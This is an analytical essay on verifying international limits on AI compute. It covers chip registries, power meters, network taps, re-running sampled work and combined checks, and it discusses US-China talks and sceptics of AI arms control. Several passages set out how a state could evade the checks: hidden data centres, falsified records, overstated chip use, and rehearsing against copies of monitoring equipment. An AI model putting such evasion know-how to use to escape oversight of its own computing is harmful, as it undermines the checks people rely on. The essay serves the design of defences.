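One response is for an agreement to reserve the AI chips for approved models and make agents run their own code on ordinary processors, extending the treatment that Baker and colleagues suggest for non-AI jobs. An agent could still analyse a spreadsheet or test a website, but it could not secretly train a large model. The rule would hinder agents that do AI research, since their experiments need AI chips. These agents would have to submit each experiment as a declared job, and a busy team could soon reach the limit on declarations.

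Another possibility is to treat the agent's code as part of the record. If the model's calculations are repeatable, a checker can confirm that the model wrote the code, then run the code again with the same inputs. This works only when everything the code needs is inside the data centre, because the Verifier cannot see the work of outside computers.

Developers release new versions of even conventional software too often for a slow approval process. Cankaya found that one major update to Nvidia's software changed a model's internal numbers by 1–5%. If approval took three months, operators would run old software with known security flaws, and the Verifier would have to keep old versions to repeat old jobs.

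An agreement could set requirements for a program's structure instead of listing every permitted version. The rule about the form of training code does this, since a company could change *u* without changing the overall structure. For urgent updates, the operator could register the new program's hash, start running the program and let reviewers examine it afterwards. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping programs for later analysis, which might deter long-running violations even if today's tests would miss them, but cannot undo a violation that takes only a few days.

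### Which jobs can be made simple

The easiest job to check is a service in which one approved model receives text and returns text without using outside tools. The operator can easily record its settings, and a checker can reproduce a sample of its replies. A checker can also verify many scientific simulations by rerunning them in pieces, though each type needs its own test.

Developers can make training on a fixed dataset fairly simple to check if they accept a random data order, a standard code structure and repeatable calculations. They would lose some freedom to experiment, including the freedom to plan the order of the data. Reinforcement learning is harder to check, and the more an agent acts on the outside world during training, the less of the training a checker can repeat.

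If an agent browses the internet and runs its own programs, rules can make its work simple only by removing much of what makes the agent useful. States could allow a limited amount of such work without full checks. Harack and colleagues suggest that an agreement could begin by exempting a few jobs or sites and reduce the exemptions over time. The limit would have to apply to a state's total computing power. Exempting 2% of the chips at a site with 100,000 would cover only 2,000 chips, but doing the same at 50 such sites would cover 100,000, enough for a very large secret project if the Prover could link them.

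## Combining the checks: reliability, secrecy and control

Suppose a state declares that it uses 50,000 H100s at one site only to answer customers' questions with an approved model, but secretly uses 5,000 of them for three months to train a forbidden one. At 40% utilisation, the training run would perform about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, 15 times the limit in the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). No single check would be certain to catch this, but the state would have to evade several.

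### The same training run in two places

The chips never leave their racks, so counting them reveals nothing. The state must still account for 10.8 million chip-hours. If it declares the chips idle, an electricity meter will show that they were running. If it invents customer conversations to fill the time, a tenth of the site's records will be false, and a Verifier who reruns 30 records at random will have a 96% chance of finding at least one false one.

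A cleverer state would keep genuine records but overstate how many chips the declared work needed. Rerunning the work would not expose this, and an energy meter might not either. But the 5,000 chips fill about 40 pods, which need fast links to train together, and an inspector might find the cables. The rhythm of training might also show up on the site's main meter.

Harack and colleagues use the term "compound verification" for combining checks so that one makes up for the weakness of another. Their example is confidential computing, which an attacker can defeat by tampering with the chip. Guarding each chip from the factory onwards would make tampering harder.

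The state could also run the same project in a building it has not declared. The table compares what each check might find.

| Check | 5,000 chips at the declared site | 5,000 chips at a hidden site |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and inspections | Nothing | A gap of 5,000, if the registry ever listed the chips |
| Power | Training's rhythm, or unexplained consumption | A load of about 8 MW among many similar ones |
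| Network speed limit | Forbidden fast links between pods | Nothing |
| Taps and re-execution | False or missing records | Nothing |
| Reports from the chips | An unapproved program | Nothing, unless the chips need licences to run |
| Informants and intelligence | Engineers and operators | Also builders, suppliers and neighbours |

Most of the equipment is useless against the hidden site because nobody has installed it there.

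### Independent and common failures

When several checks apply to the same violation, the Prover has to beat them all. Harack and colleagues give an example in which it has a 20% chance of getting past one check and a 5% chance of getting past another. If the checks are fully independent, the chance of getting past both is

0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1%.

The multiplication is valid only if nothing can defeat both checks at once. Suppose there is a 3% chance of such a common failure, perhaps because the Prover has corrupted a factory that made parts for both devices. The Prover then succeeds with probability

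0.03 + 0.97 × 0.01 = 0.0397, or about 4%.

Most of the remaining risk comes from the common failure. Adding a third independent check that missed one violation in ten would reduce the total only to 3.1%, while halving the risk of common failure would reduce it to 2.5%. A Verifier may therefore gain more from using different suppliers and separate inspection teams than from adding another device.

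A hidden site is an extreme case of common failure. It defeats the meters, taps, speed limits and reruns together, because they all depend on the Verifier knowing where to put them. Only checks that work from outside can help. Suppose the chip count misses a hidden site 50% of the time, satellites and grid records miss it 80% of the time, and informants and intelligence agencies miss it 50% of the time. If these checks are independent, the site escapes with probability

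0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2, or 20%.

A state with a 4% chance of success at its declared site and a 20% chance at a hidden site would build the hidden one. The outside checks are not really independent either, because a smaller project needs fewer chips, less power and fewer people, which weakens every check.

Longer monitoring favors the Verifier, because a Prover that wants to keep its cheating secret has to escape detection every time. If a project has a 90% chance of escaping detection in any one month, and the months are independent, it has only a 28% chance of lasting a year undetected. But Cankaya points out that a state could rehearse its attack on a copy of the monitoring equipment. The months would then not be independent, because a trick that worked in one month would probably work in the next.

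Cankaya's working paper takes its standard for deterrence from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. Cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds the expected gain. The loss must therefore be more than 1.25 times the gain if the chance of detection is 80%, and more than four times the gain if it is 25%. A state that expected a decisive military advantage might cheat in either case.

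### False alarms

More checks also produce more false alarms. If each of the two checks in Harack and colleagues' example gave a false alarm in 5% of years, an honest Prover would face a false alarm in nearly 10% of years. If the Verifier acted only when both checks raised an alarm, false accusations would fall to one year in 400, but the chance of catching a real violation would fall from 99% to 76%.

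Cankaya warns that a Prover that can dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction has little reason to fear being caught, but that a Verifier that treats every fault as cheating will soon destroy the agreement. The working paper cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. It proposes investigating anomalies in steps, each revealing more than the last, until both sides know the cause. A guilty Prover might refuse to take part, but Baker and colleagues suggest that states could presume that a refusal indicates a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

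### What the whole system would reveal

Harack and colleagues warn that combining checks may threaten a state's security more than any single check would. For example, a registry shows how many chips a company has, a meter shows when they are busy, and the number of hashes from a network tap shows roughly how much text they send out. From all three, a rival could estimate how efficiently the company runs its models, which is a valuable commercial secret. A program in a data centre that both sides had inspected could protect this secret by combining the records and releasing only a verdict.

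Model weights have the best protection, because the Verifier receives only hashes and verdicts, and in Cankaya's design the Prover can read everything a tap sends out. The Verifier could still try to recruit the inspectors, so Cankaya suggests the Prover could insist on teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another. No one has yet tested these protections against a real intelligence agency.

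To protect military locations, Harack and colleagues suggest a cryptographic escrow. The state lists its sensitive sites and gives the Verifier a commitment to each entry without revealing what the entry contains. It then reveals a few entries at a time, after long delays at first and more quickly as the agreement matures. If 10 entries in a list of 200 were false, opening 20 at random would have a 66% chance of exposing at least one. However, a false entry could go unnoticed for as long as the delay lasts, and opening entries cannot uncover a site that the state left off the list.

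States could also delay checks on recent work. A six-month delay would help keep current military plans secret, but a three-month training run would be over before anyone looked for it. If states exempted some sites, the number and size of the exemptions would show roughly how much computing the armed forces used.

The layout of the power grid is harder to protect. To look for an 8 MW site, a Verifier would want local records covering a whole region. These records show which substations supply military bases, hospitals and weapons factories, so they would be very useful to an enemy planning sabotage. The proposals for confidential checking deal mainly with data from inside data centres. States could extend the idea by having an agreed program search the grid records and report only unexplained loads. Each report would still reveal a location, and some would reveal secret sites that had nothing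 to do with AI.

### Control of the records and the off switch

Baker and colleagues warn that unrestrained verification could hinder innovation and centralise information and power. One safeguard is to split the records between the Prover and the Verifier, as Cankaya's design does, so that no international agency has an archive worth stealing. Baker and colleagues would also limit verification to large-scale computing, which would exempt most universities and small companies.

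The power to switch chips off is more dangerous than the power to inspect them. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Suppose the Prover, the Verifier and a third country each have a vote. If two votes are enough, the Verifier and an allied third country could disable the Prover's computers during a war. If the vote must be unanimous, a guilty Prover could veto its own punishment. More voters might help, but rival states would have to agree on which countries were neutral.

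States could avoid this problem by building devices that only report and leaving governments to decide how to respond. But they would have to give up expiring licences, one of the few tools that could stop an undetected cluster.

### Customers' data

Monitoring machines rather than controlling personnel spares AI researchers the travel bans and constant surveillance they might otherwise face. But customers' conversations pass through these machines, so monitoring could compromise the privacy of AI users, who far outnumber the people building AI.

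Hashes hide these conversations from a foreign Verifier but not from the Prover's own government, and the Prover has to store conversations that a company might otherwise have deleted. Cankaya assumes that in the worst case a government and all its companies work together to cheat. That is sensible for designing a treaty, but it means users cannot count on the company to protect the archive from the state. Deleting the records sooner would protect users better, but the Verifier could no longer re-examine old work.

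A Verifier needs to check only a small fraction of conversations. If it sampled 3,200 a day, each 6,000 tokens long, from a service that handled a trillion tokens a day, it would check about one in 50,000, and only software would read the sampled conversations.

Whether monitoring machines intrudes less on individuals therefore depends on the rule being enforced. To enforce a limit on training, the checking software needs conversations only as evidence that the chips were serving customers, so it does not have to assess what anyone said. To enforce a ban on dangerous uses, the software must assess what people ask, perhaps in most of their conversations. This surveillance would be lighter than that of a tracked researcher, but it would affect far more people.

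### Readiness at the end of 2026

| Stage | Examples |
|---|---|
| Already in use for other purposes | Factory records, seals, cameras, electricity meters, satellite images, optical splitters, confidential computing, Nvidia's location software |
| Tested in experiments or simulations | Detecting training from a chip's electrical current, exact reruns of inference, hashing network traffic |
| Design only | Worldwide chip registry, neutral data centre, guarantee processors |

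Harack and colleagues thought that making rules on data-centre computing verifiable would take a few years of serious effort, and they specify five years in their summary table.

Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every obstacle they identified, but they expect a Prover to be able to get round the hardware checks until researchers make substantial progress. Their selection of open problems includes 11 for the hardware layers, four of which concern security features inside AI chips. A scheme based on separate devices, such as Harack and colleagues', could largely do without those features, but it would probably still need better ways to interpret network data, detect forged records and estimate efficiency, as well as server enclosures that reliably resist tampering.

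The enclosures are easier to schedule than the research problems, which may take much longer than anyone expects. Researchers have made progress since 2025 on current sensors and repeatable calculations, but the large programme that Harack and colleagues had in mind has barely begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that in July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers were still asking the US government to support work on such tools. Amodo makes sensing equipment for this purpose and would benefit from the funding.

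AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* takes the opposite view of readiness, arguing that inspectors who work alongside staff, use simple techniques and have access to the hardware could make it extremely difficult to carry out an unapproved training run unnoticed. This is plausible at a company that has admitted the inspectors, but it offers little help with a building they do not know about.

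Even with better hardware, a Verifier could know exactly which model a state was running but not whether that model was dangerous. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its research on verification notes that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

Cankaya wants a system that states can deploy within weeks or months, at less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. For a $9.3 billion data centre, these limits are $930 million and $93 million. The taps would cost very little by comparison, and 30 resident inspectors at $200,000 each would cost $6 million a year. Lost computing time could cost much more. A daily memory wipe would take up 2% of capacity, worth $186 million at the purchase price, and a weekly wipe would cost about a seventh as much.

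### American and Chinese work on verification

Vice President JD Vance has said he does not know whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, partly because China might not pause. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes him to show why verification matters.

The United States and China held a dialogue on AI safety in 2024 and no others for the next two years, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. Chinese and Western experts kept meeting in a dozen unofficial dialogues. After President Trump and President Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, China announced new official talks, but the United States did not at first issue a matching statement. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warned that the talks would be vulnerable to concerns about access and verification.

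In September, US and Chinese negotiators proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wanted the leaders to start addressing the pace of AI development at their summit that month. The two countries agreed on a channel for AI incidents and scheduled further talks for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Such a channel needs little verification, because each side decides what to report.

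Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump spoke against global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the meeting left disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. The United States had tightened its chip restrictions shortly before the meeting. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed on basic safety rules, but this is weak evidence because it comes from a news aggregator.

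The clearest commitment appears in US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account of the meeting. He told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is one of the hardest promises to verify. Harack and colleagues expect verification of rules on AI weapons to remain limited even after five years of serious effort. An inspector could examine a weapon's wiring to confirm that its AI cannot fire it, but the inspection would reveal military secrets. The state could also change the software later, or let a distant AI system send the firing signal. Monitoring data centres does little to prevent either of these.

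Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), whose 12 authors include Chinese and Western researchers. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* examines how governments could turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that a Verifier can check. It describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, so evidence from infrastructure adds to the other two and does not replace them. Shih, Song and colleagues consider some mechanisms more mature than others and call for more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and industry. They also discuss how to develop verification technology that both countries can trust.

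Joint development would let each side look for weaknesses before relying on the equipment. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) considers verification suitable for such work and cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The experiment helped the two governments make progress on arms control. An AI equivalent could begin with a small cluster that contained no secrets, on which each team would try to hide a training run from the other.

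Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends starting with regular exchanges about risks, and discussing red lines or limits on releasing models only after the two sides have rebuilt some trust. That order is probably realistic, but trials of verification equipment don't need to wait that long, because they don't commit either side to a limit.

### The sceptics' case

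The strongest opposition comes from Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They argue that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, and that this approach does not apply to AI, a general-purpose technology. The same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email without any change an inspector could see. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument.

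The objection holds for a chip registry used alone. But meters can count chip-hours, and a Verifier can rerun samples of the work to test what the chips were doing, although both methods have gaps. Dodge and Hochberg also cite chip smuggling to show how leaky hardware controls are. Yet they recommend stricter export controls, which depend on tracking the same chips without China's help.

Dodge and Hochberg's political argument is harder to answer. They expect that courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not obey it. They believe China favours AI agreements because it is behind and wants to slow its rivals. MIRI reads Chinese statements more hopefully. Its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi's call at the 2026 World AI Forum to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss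 of control" and his support for technological monitoring. Public statements cannot settle which reading is right. If Dodge and Hochberg are right about China's intentions, an agreement without verification would favour the side with weaker courts, which makes checks on the ground more important.

They also point out that other countries knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the political will to stop it. In terms of Aumann and Lindell's rule, the chance of detection was high but the penalty for being caught was small. Meters and network taps can't increase that penalty, so states would have to agree on penalties in advance and be willing to impose them on a major power.

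Other doubts concern the terms of a deal more than the means of checking it. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will reject any agreement on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and recommends that the United States be prepared to threaten trade restrictions to obtain a mutual deal. *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) expresses doubt that the two countries can slow down at all, but argues that they can still make the race safer. Verification would then have a narrower purpose, such as confirming that each side had tested its models or secured them against theft. Harack and colleagues' neutral data centre could run many of those tests, and the Verifier would not have to prove that no hidden site existed.
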